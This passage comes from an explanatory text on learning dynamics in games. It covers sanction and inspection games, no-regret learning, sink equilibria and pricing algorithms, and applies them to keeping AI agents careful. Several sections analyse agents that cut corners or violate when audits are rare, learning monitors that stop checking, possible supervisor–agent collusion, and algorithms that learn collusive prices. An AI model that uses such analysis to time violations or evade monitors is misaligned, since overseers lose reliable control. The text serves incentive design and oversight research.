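| Starting above the mixed equilibrium | 45% | 51% | 65% | 86% |
| Starting below it | 35% | 30% | 20% | 8% |

At exactly 40 per cent, both actions earn 1.6 and nothing changes. But two agents that start together above or below that point move away from it. A lower learning rate only slows them down.

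Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) show in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* that exponential weights with very small steps becomes the replicator dynamics. An agent's probability of choosing an action replaces that action's share of a population. Each learner has its own probabilities, however, so two learners behave like two separate populations. In Chicken, a single population can settle on a stable mixture of aggressive and yielding agents, but two learners diverge until one is always aggressive and the other always yields.

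### Why only strict equilibria attract

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that what happens at 40 per cent happens generally. When agents learn by follow the regularized leader, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable. The proof assumes that agents update in continuous time and see exact payoffs.

Their proof tracks the agents' scores instead of their probabilities. An agent's scores grow at a rate that depends on the other agents' choices, not its own. Learning therefore cannot shrink the volume of a cloud of starting points, measured in scores. If it squeezes the cloud in one direction, it must stretch it in another.

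In the sanction game, each agent's score gap is its score for Careful minus its score for Cut Corners. Near the mixed equilibrium, the sum of the two gaps' deviations from their equilibrium values grows, while the difference between the deviations shrinks. By the time the sum has doubled, the difference has halved. The agents approach the equilibrium if one starts slightly too careful and the other too careless by exactly the right amount. Any imbalance grows and eventually carries both agents away. An equilibrium that attracted every nearby starting point would have to shrink the whole cloud of starting points to a single point.

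This argument does not apply to strict equilibria because they are infinitely far away when measured in scores. Under exponential weights, an agent is careful with certainty only if its score gap is infinite. A set of starting points can therefore move outwards forever and keep its size in scores while the probabilities converge. For example, score gaps of 5 and 6 correspond to being careful 99.3 and 99.8 per cent of the time, while gaps of 10 and 11 correspond to 99.995 and 99.998 per cent.

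The theorem does not cover games in which an unused action earns exactly the same payoff as the equilibrium action. Almost any small change in the payoffs removes such a tie, but the sanction game has one at s = 1. At that value, play moves away from the careful equilibrium, as it does in the replicator dynamics.

Real agents rarely see exact payoffs, and often they learn only what their own action earned. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extended the result to both cases. An agent that sees only its own payoff can estimate the payoff of each action by dividing what it earned by the probability of the action it took, and counting every other action as zero. If it chooses Careful 45 per cent of the time, and this time chose it and earned 4, it credits Careful with 4/0.45, or about 8.9, and Cut Corners with zero. These estimates are right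 on average, but they vary widely for actions the agent rarely takes. The agent therefore adds some random exploration and gradually reduces it.

Giannou and colleagues show that even when agents know less, strict equilibria are still the only stable ones, meaning that nearby learners stay close to them and converge to them with a probability as near to 1 as desired. This result requires suitable learning and exploration rates and excludes games with exact ties.

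The sanction game at s = 1.6 shows why noise does not change which equilibria learning algorithms can settle on. Near the careful equilibrium, Careful is better by almost 0.6 per round on average, and this advantage accumulates while random errors partly cancel out. At the mixed equilibrium, the two actions are equally good only on average. In any single round, Careful is better by 0.6 if the partner was careful, and Cut Corners is better by 0.4 if it was not. Every round therefore moves the agent away from the equilibrium probability, and nothing reliably moves it back.

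Bravo and Mertikopoulos had already shown, for agents that learn continuously, that strict equilibria stay stable and attracting however noisy the payoffs are. They also found that, under noise, agents approach a strict equilibrium faster if their learning parameter stays large and constant, but keep regret lowest if it shrinks over time. An agent tuned for low regret may therefore take longer to settle into safe behaviour.

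### What the equivalence leaves open

The equivalence makes strictness much more important for a designer. Strict equilibria pass the earlier tests of surviving rare mistakes and small invasions, but so do some other equilibria. For these learners, in all but the borderline games, an equilibrium must be strict to be stable.

But the result is local: it applies only to agents that start close enough to the equilibrium, and it does not specify how close. At s = 1.6, careful behaviour and cutting corners are both strict, so both attract nearby agents, and the agents that started at 35 per cent ended up cutting corners. At s = 1.01, careful behaviour is still strict and therefore stable, but two agents that start with the same probability of behaving carefully reach it only if that probability is above 99 per cent.

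Even agents that start close enough reach the equilibrium only with high probability, because a run of misleading early payoffs can drive them away, possibly permanently. If a game has no strict equilibrium, these learners have no stable point to settle on and may cycle instead. The theorems cover only one family of algorithms, and a language model that reads its past results in a prompt may follow a different rule.

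### Safe sets instead of safe points

A designer may not need agents to settle on one combination of actions if everything they keep doing is safe. Suppose a block permits each player one or more actions. The block is closed under better replies if each player's actions outside it earn strictly less than all of that player's actions inside it, whatever combination of permitted actions the others use. Boone and Mertikopoulos proved that, for exponential weights and similar rules that never quite abandon an action, a block is stable and attracting exactly when it is closed under better replies. A closed block with one action per player is a strict equilibrium.

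Suppose there are two safe ways to be careful, testing first and reviewing first. When both agents are careful, one earns 4.2 if they work in the same order and 3.2 if they don't, and the other's payoffs are reversed. This is Matching Pennies inside the safe block. The only equilibrium there is for each agent to pick an order at random, which earns each of them 3.7 on average, and learners won't settle on it. That does no harm as long as they stay inside the block.

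Keeping them there takes a larger sanction than the Nash condition requires. An agent that cuts corners while its partner is careful earns 5 − s. For the mixed equilibrium, 5 − s must be at most 3.7, so a sanction of 1.3 is enough. For the block to be closed, 5 − s must be below 3.2, the worst payoff a careful agent can get, so the sanction must exceed 1.8.

The extra 0.5 matters because learners don't always switch to their best action first. At s = 1.6, an agent working in the wrong order earns 3.2. It could earn 4.2 by changing the order or 3.4 by cutting corners. If past experience has led it to almost stop trying the other order, it may start cutting corners before it rediscovers the better option, which gives its partner a reason to cut corners too.

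Learners that start near a closed block approach it at an exponential rate if they use exponential weights. With some other rules in the family, which can drop an action completely, they reach it in a finite number of steps. Both results hold with a constant learning rate, even if agents see only their own payoffs.

Every game has at least one closed block, the set of all actions, which is closed because there are no actions outside it. A designer therefore has to find the smallest closed blocks and check that every combination in them is safe. Random audits can fail this check if the monitor is itself a learner that loses some reward for each audit and gains some for each offence it catches. If agents are careful, the monitor does better by not auditing. If it does not audit, agents do better by cutting corners, and then auditing is worthwhile again. The only closed block is the whole game,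 including the combination in which an agent cuts corners and nobody checks. A designer can avoid this by fixing the audit rate in advance, so that the monitor no longer adapts and the average sanction s is part of the rules.

Flokas and colleagues proved, again for learning rules that always give every action some probability, that any stable and attracting set contains at least one combination of strategies in which no agent randomises. A designer therefore cannot rely on learning to keep every agent permanently playing each action with moderate probability.

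### Learners that do not know one another's payoffs

The obstacle affects a broad class of learning rules. Learning is uncoupled if each player adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not the other players' payoffs. Agents built by rival firms would normally learn this way. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no smooth uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one. They did not assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the difficulty comes entirely from players not knowing each other's payoffs.

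One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players are arranged in a circle, and each picks one of two actions, wanting to choose a different action from the next player. In the only equilibrium, every player picks each action with probability 1/2.

Player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1 may have to play 51:49 to keep player 3 indifferent, while the other two stay at 50:50. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must let player 1 rest at 51:49 in this new game. But player 1 does not know player 3's payoffs, and everything it does know is the same in both games, so it must also rest at 51:49 in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50:50.

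The same reasoning applies to each player, so no player's rule corrects its own drift. The growth rates of small disturbances around the equilibrium therefore add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative, as they would have to be for play to return reliably to the equilibrium.

The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but uncoupled rules converge to equilibria in several families of games. These include two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. In a potential game, a single function gives every player's gain from changing its action. The sanction game is a potential game, so the theorem does not rule out convergence there. The theorem matters to a designer who wants one learning rule to be safe in whatever games the agents later face.

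Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be sure of reaching a pure equilibrium if one exists. That need not be the equilibrium the designer wants, and at s = 1.6 it could be mutual corner-cutting.

### Mixed equilibria that learners can reach

The rules that fail in Jordan's game react only to the current state of play. A higher-order learner keeps extra variables, such as a running average of its payoffs, which it can use to forecast payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied games made up of pairwise interactions. They proved that for any isolated equilibrium in which every player uses all its actions, some uncoupled higher-order rule converges to it from nearby starting points. In a simulation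 of Jordan's game, play converged to the equilibrium when just one of the three players forecast payoffs.

However, the rule has to suit the game. Any rule of the type they studied that succeeds in Jordan's game fails when one player's payoffs are multiplied by a suitable constant, even though this changes nobody's best responses. In the follow-up *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) extended the positive result to finite games in general and to players that see only their own payoffs. They also constructed pairs of games for which no single higher-order rule can learn both mixed equilibria.

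The 2023 paper is more reassuring about the sanction game with s between 1 and 2. Higher-order learners can reach the mixed equilibrium of such a game only if they are internally unstable. An unstable learner may fail to settle on the best action even when payoffs never change, though almost any sensible learner would do so. A designer therefore has little reason to fear that ordinary agents will get stuck at the mixed equilibrium, where they would be careful only part of the time.

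Much simpler learners can reach some mixed equilibria. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) relax the requirement that play return to the equilibrium after a disturbance. Their condition, uniform stability, requires that after a small disturbance play circles the equilibrium, to a first approximation, without spiraling inward or outward, however each player scales its own adjustments. The mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies meets this condition, but that of the sanction game does not.

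If the condition holds throughout a region around the equilibrium, So and Ma show that learners can get as close to it as desired. In their model, each agent repeatedly moves part of the way towards a quantal response, which is a noisy best response. With less noise, the agents settle closer to the Nash equilibrium, but they must take smaller steps. Once the noise is low, cutting it by a factor of ten requires steps about a hundred times smaller. Convergence is slower than at a strict equilibrium.

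So and Ma also prove that no small joint change from a mixed equilibrium of this kind would benefit every player, which makes it collectively rational in a limited sense. A strict equilibrium need not have this property. In the sanction game with s below 1, mutual corner-cutting is a strict equilibrium and attracts learners, although both agents would earn more if both were careful.

The limitation is that the result ignores any part of a player's payoff that the player cannot influence. At s = 1.6, suppose one agent is careful with probability p and its partner with probability r. The agent's average payoff is

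(p − 0.4)(r − 0.4) + 3.4r + 0.24.

So and Ma's notion of collective rationality counts only the product at the start, because the agent's own choice does not affect the rest. But 3.4r is what the agent gains from its partner's care, which is the most important part for safety. The same kind of term could be added to Matching Pennies by giving each player 10 points whenever the other shows heads. Both players would then do far better if they always showed heads, but they would still learn to show heads only half the time, because neither can earn the extra points through its own choice.

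## When learning settles on no equilibrium

Some games have no strict equilibrium for learners to settle on. One that matters for safety is the game between an agent and an inspector who chooses when to check. Suppose the agent gains 1 from an uncaught violation and loses 3 if caught. The inspector loses 1 by checking and 4 from an uncaught violation. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
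|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | −3, −1 | 1, −4 |

The learning monitor in the previous section had the same problem. Whatever the two sides do, one of them would rather have done something else. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that this conflict leaves inspection games with a single equilibrium, in which both sides randomise.

If the inspector checks with probability c, a violation earns the agent (1 − c) − 3c = 1 − 4c on average and compliance earns 0, so the agent is indifferent only at c = 1/4. If the agent violates with probability v, the inspector loses 4v on average by not checking and 1 by checking, so the inspector is indifferent only at v = 1/4. Therefore, in the only equilibrium, the inspector checks a quarter of the time and the agent violates a quarter of the time.

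Each side's equilibrium rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so a higher fine reduces checking but not violations. If the fine rises from 3 to 9, the checking rate falls to 10%, but the agent still violates 25% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same pattern for an AI system that solves problems and an auditor that checks its work. In laboratory experiments with people that the paper cites, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

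Learners do not settle at this equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, the two rates change as follows:

dv/dt = v(1 − v)(1 − 4c)

dc/dt = c(1 − c)(4v − 1).

Violations increase while checks are rare, checks increase once the violation rate passes a quarter, and the higher checking rate then reduces violations. If v is the violation rate and c is the checking rate, the product v(1 − v)³c(1 − c)³ stays constant. This product is largest at the equilibrium, so if play starts anywhere else with both sides using both actions, it stays on a loop around the equilibrium. On one such loop, both rates swing between about 4 and 60 per cent. Learners that use exponential weights with a fixed step size do worse, because every update moves them onto a slightly wider loop.

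### Committing to a checking rate

The cycle disappears if the inspector fixes its checking rate in advance and cannot revise it, because then only the agent is still learning. At any rate above a quarter, 1 − 4c is negative, so compliance is strictly best for the agent.

Commitment also reduces the inspector's losses. In equilibrium the inspector loses 1 per round on average, whether it checks or not. If it commits to checking 26 per cent of the time and the agent complies, it loses only 0.26. The deterrent is weak at that rate, because the agent would lose just 0.04 on average by violating. At a rate of 50 per cent, the agent would lose 1 by violating, and the inspector loses 0.5, still only half its equilibrium loss. Under commitment, a larger fine also helps. With a fine of 9, any rate above 10 per cent is enough to deter violations.

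*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) traces the idea to Michael Maschler, who studied an inspector with a limited number of inspections. If the inspector announces essentially the same random strategy it would use in equilibrium, the inspectee is certain to act legally for as long as inspections remain.

The designer has to keep the commitment even after it has worked, when every check costs money and finds nothing. For a designer who can't bind itself, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* points to research on delegating the monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards. This can restore commitment, but the supervisor and the agent could then collude.

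### What no-regret learning guarantees

Learners that never settle may still have no regret, meaning that in the long run no single fixed action would have earned them more. This limits their average behaviour. Let z be the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurs. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

uᵢ(k, z₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(z) for every player i and every action k,

where the left side is what player i would earn by always choosing k while the others' play stayed the same. One can picture a mediator who draws a combination from z and tells each player its part. Players must decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, and nobody gains by refusing. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

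*Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) explains that if every player has no regret, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, even if the players use different algorithms. The average may keep moving within that set.

In the inspection game, the set contains a single point. Let c be the share of rounds with a check, a the share with a caught violation and b the share with an uncaught one. The four conditions are

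- c ≤ 4a, or the inspector would gain by never checking;
- b ≥ 3a, or the agent would gain by always complying;
- c + 4b ≤ 1, or the inspector would gain by always checking;
- b − 3a ≥ 1 − 4c, or the agent would gain by always violating.

The first three imply that c is at most 1/4. The first, third and fourth imply that it is at least 1/4. It follows that a = 1/16 and b = 3/16, exactly as in the Nash equilibrium. Any two no-regret learners will therefore average an uncaught violation in about 19 per cent of rounds. The guarantee says nothing about timing, so violations may still come in bursts. (Debate training, in which two models argue against each other, raises the same problem of good averages hiding cycles.)

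In other games the set can be large and include very bad behaviour. In the previous section's four-action example, two players had no regret while using only the strictly dominated actions B and D. In the more general version in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012), such play is a coarse correlated equilibrium as long as B and D earn at most 1/2 less than the actions that dominate them. This can happen because A always beats B and C always beats D, but no single action beats both.

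An agent that learns without regret will still settle on the safe action if that action is strictly dominant. Suppose the safe action earns at least δ > 0 more than any alternative, whatever the other agents do, and the agent chooses something else in a share q of rounds. Always choosing the safe action would have earned it at least qδ more per round on average, so it has no regret only if q = 0.

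The same calculation shows that, even before learning is complete, q is at most the average regret divided by δ. In the sanction game with s = 2.5, being careful is better by at least 0.5, so an agent whose average regret has fallen to 0.01 can have cut corners in at most 2 per cent of rounds.

Many no-regret rules do better than the general guarantee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that, in two-player games, a large class of them eventually abandons strictly dominated actions. These rules choose only actions that would have earned more on average than the player actually got. A designer can rely on this result only if they know the agents use such a rule, because having no regret does not by itself guarantee it.

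### Could a better learning rule always reach equilibrium?

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem shows that no smooth learning rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game when players do not know one another's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues removed the restriction on what players know. They considered every continuous, deterministic rule for updating mixed strategies that stays put at each Nash equilibrium, and proved that in some games no such rule converges to the equilibria from every starting point.

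Their proof uses a game with many ties.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Of the nine cells, all except Top–Centre, Middle–Left and Bottom–Right are Nash equilibria. Because of the ties, a player can randomise between neighbouring equilibria and the result is still an equilibrium, so the equilibria are connected in a closed ring.

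Learning can't converge to the ring, in the required sense, from every starting point. If it did, it would continuously shrink the space of all mixed strategies to a thin band around the ring. The band has a hole but the full space doesn't, and a continuous process of this kind can't create one.

The theorem uses a strong definition of convergence. A continuous measure of progress, called a Lyapunov function, must fall at every step until play reaches an equilibrium, and it must have the same value throughout each connected set of equilibria. The theorem does not cover learning rules with random steps. Even a rule that jumps to a random point each time will eventually land close to an equilibrium, although this may take exponentially long.

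*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) substantially revises what the theorem means for learning. It points out that the proof needs both the ties and the strong definition of convergence. Almost all games are non-degenerate, meaning their payoffs have no such ties, and convergent rules exist for these games. The simplest rule picks one equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues had already described a version of this rule. Even in games with ties, it converges if the measure of progress is allowed to differ between joined equilibria.

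In the inspection game, this rule would send both rates directly to a quarter. But neither player can take a step unless someone already knows where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues show that this is a general obstacle for the rule. A single step from any point defines a line that passes through an equilibrium, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium on a given line. If the step were easy to compute in every game, finding an equilibrium would be easy too. That would mean P = PPAD, where PPAD is a class of problems and finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. Most computer scientists doubt this.

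Their other family of rules divides the strategy space into regions and draws play towards a different equilibrium in each. If an algorithm could compute these rules' steps efficiently in every non-degenerate game, then NP would equal RP, and many problems that seem hard would have fast randomised algorithms.

From these results they formulate the Impossibility Conjecture, which is that if every game has a learning rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium and whose steps are easy to compute, then P = PPAD. Nobody has proved it. The difficulty is that such a rule could take exponentially many steps, so its existence would not immediately provide a fast way to find equilibria. They prove a weaker version, which also assumes that the measure of progress is easy to compute. They also show that one natural approach to the full conjecture, which queries the rule at a limited number of points without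 looking inside it, can't succeed unless P = PPAD.

For a designer, the theorem is now less of a barrier than its title suggests, because it doesn't prevent learners from reaching a strict equilibrium in a game built to have one. But nobody has a practical learning rule that reaches equilibrium in every game, and there is growing evidence that none exists.

### Sink equilibria

If learners do not generally reach a Nash equilibrium, a theorist can start from what they do instead. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) proposed treating the long-run behaviour of a learning process as the solution of a game. That behaviour can be hard to describe, so later researchers have looked for it in the preference graph, a much simpler object.

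A game can be drawn as a graph with one point for each combination of the players' actions. An arrow runs from one combination to another if one player can make the change alone without lowering their own payoff. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations where the arrows lead from any combination to any other, but never out of the set. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, and a strict Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single point.

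The inspection game's graph is a loop:

comply, no check → violate, no check → violate, check → comply, check → comply, no check.

Its only sink is the whole game. The sanction game at s = 1.5 has two sinks, one where both agents are careful and one where both cut corners. If only one agent is careful, an arrow leads to each sink.

Jordan's game, in which three players each want to differ from the next player in a circle, has a sink that covers part of the game. If the actions are 0 and 1, the sink is

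001 → 101 → 100 → 110 → 010 → 011 → 001.

The cycle leaves out two combinations, 000 and 111, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. Under the replicator dynamics, play that starts near this cycle of six combinations converges to it.

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows that a computer can find all the sinks in close to the time it takes to read the payoff table. It also calculates the chance of ending in each sink, using a random walk that follows an arrow with probability proportional to the gain from it. In the sanction game with one careful agent and one corner-cutter, the chance that both end up careful is s − 1 by this method, which is 10 per cent at s = 1.1 and 90 per cent at s = 1.9.

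However, payoff tables grow quickly, and twenty agents with two actions each already have more than a million combinations of actions. For some games with shorter descriptions, such as those whose descriptions list only which players affect one another, finding the sinks is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Do learners stay in the sink?

An attractor is a set that play converges to from every nearby starting point. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink. Researchers had hoped that each attractor would contain exactly one, and in 2024 Biggar and Shames proved this for two-player zero-sum games.

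Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, showed that it fails in general, because each arrow describes a change by one player, whereas learners adjust at the same time. Suppose two monitors watch a system. Each would gain by resting while the other watches, but if both rest, each would gain by watching again. Suppose also that this is part of a larger game in which other profitable changes keep leading the pair back to both watching. No arrow leads to both resting, so that combination can lie outside the sink. But when both are watching, each has a reason to rest more often, and if they shift at the same time, they will sometimes rest together.

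A point like "both watching" is a local source. A sink that contains a local source is not an attractor by itself, and the true attractor must be larger. Biggar and Papadimitriou also built games in which such escape routes join two sinks into one attractor. An analyst who looked only at the graph of such a game would wrongly conclude that play starting in one sink could never reach the other.

Some sinks are safe from this problem. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proves that a sink that is a simple cycle is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. In fictitious play, each player responds to the other's past average. If play follows a stable cycle of four, such as the one in the inspection game, its average approaches a Nash equilibrium. Longer cycles do not have this property, so even the average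 can be a poor guide to the equilibrium.

For other sets, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, offer a test based on payoffs. Take any combination β inside the set and any combination α outside it. For each player, calculate the gain from switching alone to its part of α, then add up the gains:

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)].

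If the total is negative for every such pair, the set is an attractor for the replicator dynamics and many related learning rules. The monitors fail this test because, when both are watching, each gains by resting while the other keeps watching, which makes the total positive. However, some sets that fail the test are still attractors.

Abbadi and colleagues also show that the arrows limit where learning can settle but don't fully determine it. If a set is stable for learners that follow the regularized leader, no strictly profitable change by one player can lead from a combination inside the set to one outside it. But they construct a three-player game in which a set meets this condition and learners still drift out. In another example, four games have the same arrows and differ in a single payoff, yet play ends up in different places. They note that this matters when a designer turns a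 ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards, because two sets of rewards with the same ranking can lead learners to very different behaviour.

### Judging the whole attractor

When learners do not settle on an equilibrium, a designer has to judge all the outcomes they keep producing, which make up the attractor. For safety, every one of these outcomes must be acceptable, including those that occur only briefly. A good average is enough only if good behaviour in one round can offset harm from another.

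An attractor can be safer than an equilibrium, as in Jordan's game. Suppose three agents each choose one of two servers for their backups, and data is lost only if all three choose the same one. In the only Nash equilibrium, each chooses at random, so all three match in a quarter of rounds. On the cycle of six, they never all match, and the frequency of such losses falls toward zero as learning approaches the cycle. The agents also earn more: if each earns 1 when it differs from the next agent and 0 otherwise, they average 1/2 at the equilibrium and 2/3 on the cycle, where two of the three earn 1 at any time.

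Tests have to allow for slow cycles. Under the replicator dynamics, play that approaches a cycle like this one stays near each combination longer with each lap. A short trial could therefore record one steady pattern and miss the rest of the cycle.

The standard is conservative, because an attractor can include outcomes that learners rarely visit. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) give a game in which a dominated action dies out whenever players start by using all their actions, although the only attractor is the whole game. A designer who knows that agents will keep exploring every action could safely ignore some outcomes in this game.

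The inspection game has no such exception. Its arrows connect all four combinations in a cycle, so under the replicator dynamics the only attractor is the whole game, including unchecked violations. Doubling the fine or halving the cost of a check changes how much the players gain by switching, but not the direction of any arrow. Fixing the checking rate above a quarter removes the inspector's choice and makes compliance the only sink.

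## Which of several stable equilibria learners choose

With a sanction of 1.4, careful behaviour in the sanction game is a strict equilibrium. It survives rare mistakes, resists small invasions and attracts learners that start nearby. But cutting corners is also a strict equilibrium with the same properties, so a designer can't use these tests to predict which of the two a group will end up in. The outcome depends on where the agents start, what disturbs them afterwards and how they learn.

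Under the replicator dynamics, the basins of attraction of the two equilibria meet where a share 2 − s of the agents are careful. If every starting share is equally likely, careful behaviour wins with probability

1 − (2 − s) = s − 1.

Two individual learners that start independently have slightly different odds. At s = 1.6, if they use exponential weights with very small steps, both end up careful just under 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a population.

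Assuming a uniformly random start is reasonable only if the designer knows nothing about the agents. If tests show that they are careful 80 per cent of the time when first deployed, any sanction above 1.2 puts them in the right basin of attraction. They will stay there only if nothing later pushes them out.

### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of ranking strict equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player earns more in it. In the sanction game, careful behaviour does so at any sanction between 1 and 2, because two careful agents earn 4 each and two careless ones earn 2 − s. Risk dominance concerns how much the players stand to lose. In a two-player game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is the one where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. An agent loses s − 1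 by leaving the careful equilibrium and 2 − s by leaving the careless one, so careful behaviour is risk-dominant if

(s − 1)² > (2 − s)², or s > 1.5.

A simpler calculation gives the same answer. An agent that doesn't know what its partner will do, and treats both actions as equally likely, earns 2 on average by being careful and 3.5 − s by cutting corners. The two rankings therefore disagree when s is between 1 and 1.5. Harsanyi and Selten at first thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi later favoured risk dominance.

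Evolutionary models gave a separate reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, pointed out that an evolutionarily stable strategy need not be stable in the long run if random shocks keep arriving. An invasion barrier of 40 per cent stops any single invasion smaller than that, but a larger one will eventually occur by chance. Such a population never settles permanently, so the useful quantity is the share of time it spends in each state. A state is stochastically stable if this share does not shrink to zero as the shocks become very rare.

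*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) applied the idea to a finite population in which errors can occur in every period. Suppose 100 agents play the sanction game repeatedly. In each round, each agent chooses the best response to what the group did in the previous round, but with a small probability ε takes the other action by mistake. At s = 1.6, being careful is the best response if more than 40 per cent of opponents are careful.

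- If everyone is cutting corners, about 40 agents have to become careful by mistake in the same round before the rest follow. The probability is roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰.
- If everyone is careful, about 60 agents have to cut corners by mistake. The probability is roughly proportional to ε⁶⁰.

The group therefore leaves the careless state far more readily than the careful one, by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ even when the error rate is 10 per cent. As errors become rarer, this factor grows without limit, and the group spends almost all its time in the careful state.

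Leaving the careful state takes about 100(s − 1) errors and leaving the careless one takes about 100(2 − s), so the careful state is stochastically stable when s is above 1.5.

| Sanction | Random starts that end in careful behaviour | Errors needed to leave the careful state | Errors needed to leave the careless state | Stochastically stable state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | about 10 | about 90 | careless |
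| 1.4 | 40% | about 40 | about 60 | careless |
| 1.6 | 60% | about 60 | about 40 | careful |
| 1.9 | 90% | about 90 | about 10 | careful |

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) reached a similar conclusion for agents that know less. His players base their choices on incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the players typically play one equilibrium almost all the time, and in a game like this one it is the risk-dominant one.

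### How long the group has to wait

The long run may be too long to matter. At s = 1.6, if all 100 agents start by cutting corners and each errs 1 per cent of the time, forty of them will err in the same round about once in 10⁵² rounds. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the wait falls to about 340 trillion rounds, which is still 11 million years at one round per second. In practice, the starting point decides the outcome in a group of this size. The long wait can also help the designer. At s = 1.4 the careful state is not stochastically stable, but a group that starts there with an error rate of 1 per cent would also take about 10⁵² rounds to leave it.

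Small groups switch between equilibria much faster. In a group of ten at s = 1.6, four simultaneous errors are enough to move the group out of the careless state, and with an error rate of 10 per cent this happens about once in 80 rounds.

The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that large groups can also move quickly if each agent responds only to a few others. For example, the 100 agents could be arranged in a ring where each deals only with its two neighbours. At s = 1.6, an agent with one careful neighbour does best to be careful, because half of its partners are careful and it needs only 40 per cent. If two neighbouring agents become careful by mistake, each gives the other a reason to stay careful, and the agents on either side join them. With an error rate of 1 per cent, such a pair appears about once in 100 rounds. But at s = 1.4, where an agent needs 60 per cent, corner-cutting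 spreads in the same way from two neighbouring agents through a careful ring.

Counting errors also assumes that they are equally likely in both directions, but an agent is much more likely to skip a check by accident than to run every check by accident. Suppose careful agents become careless by mistake with probability ε, and careless ones become careful by mistake with probability ε². At s = 1.6, leaving the careless state then has a probability of order ε⁸⁰, compared with ε⁶⁰ for leaving the careful one, so the careless state becomes stochastically stable. Other models make the adjustment itself noisy, so that a single error can begin a drift out of the basin. This shortens the wait, but these models do not always favour the risk-dominant equilibrium. To use these results, a designer has to know something about the agents' errors as well as their payoffs.

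### Pricing algorithms

The best-measured case of learners choosing among equilibria comes from markets. When firms set prices repeatedly, competitive prices are an equilibrium, but so are high prices if each firm expects a price cut to start a price war. High prices benefit the firms and hurt their customers, so a designer or regulator would usually want to make that high-price equilibrium less stable.

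Most of these studies use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate Q(x, a) of how much it will earn in the long run if it takes action a in situation x. After each action it updates the entry it has just used:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α)Q(x, a) + α[(1 − δ)r + δ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)],

where r is the payoff it received, x′ is the new situation, α is the learning rate and δ is the weight it gives to the future. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by picking an action at random. If the situation includes last round's prices, the algorithm can learn to punish a rival for undercutting.

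In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors found that pairs of such algorithms learned to charge high prices and punish price cuts without being instructed to. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) use the same simulated market in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*. Each unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. When they forced one trained algorithm to cut its price, its rival almost always responded with low prices, and then both returned to high ones.

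In that experiment, the algorithms explore less as they learn. With Conjeaud and colleagues' settings, an algorithm with regular updates picks prices at random 37 per cent of the time after 100,000 updates and less than 0.01 per cent of the time after a million. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that this decline is a main cause of the high prices. The algorithms may have stopped experimenting before they learned to compete. If so, the apparent punishments could be a by-product of incomplete learning.

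### Learners that never stop exploring

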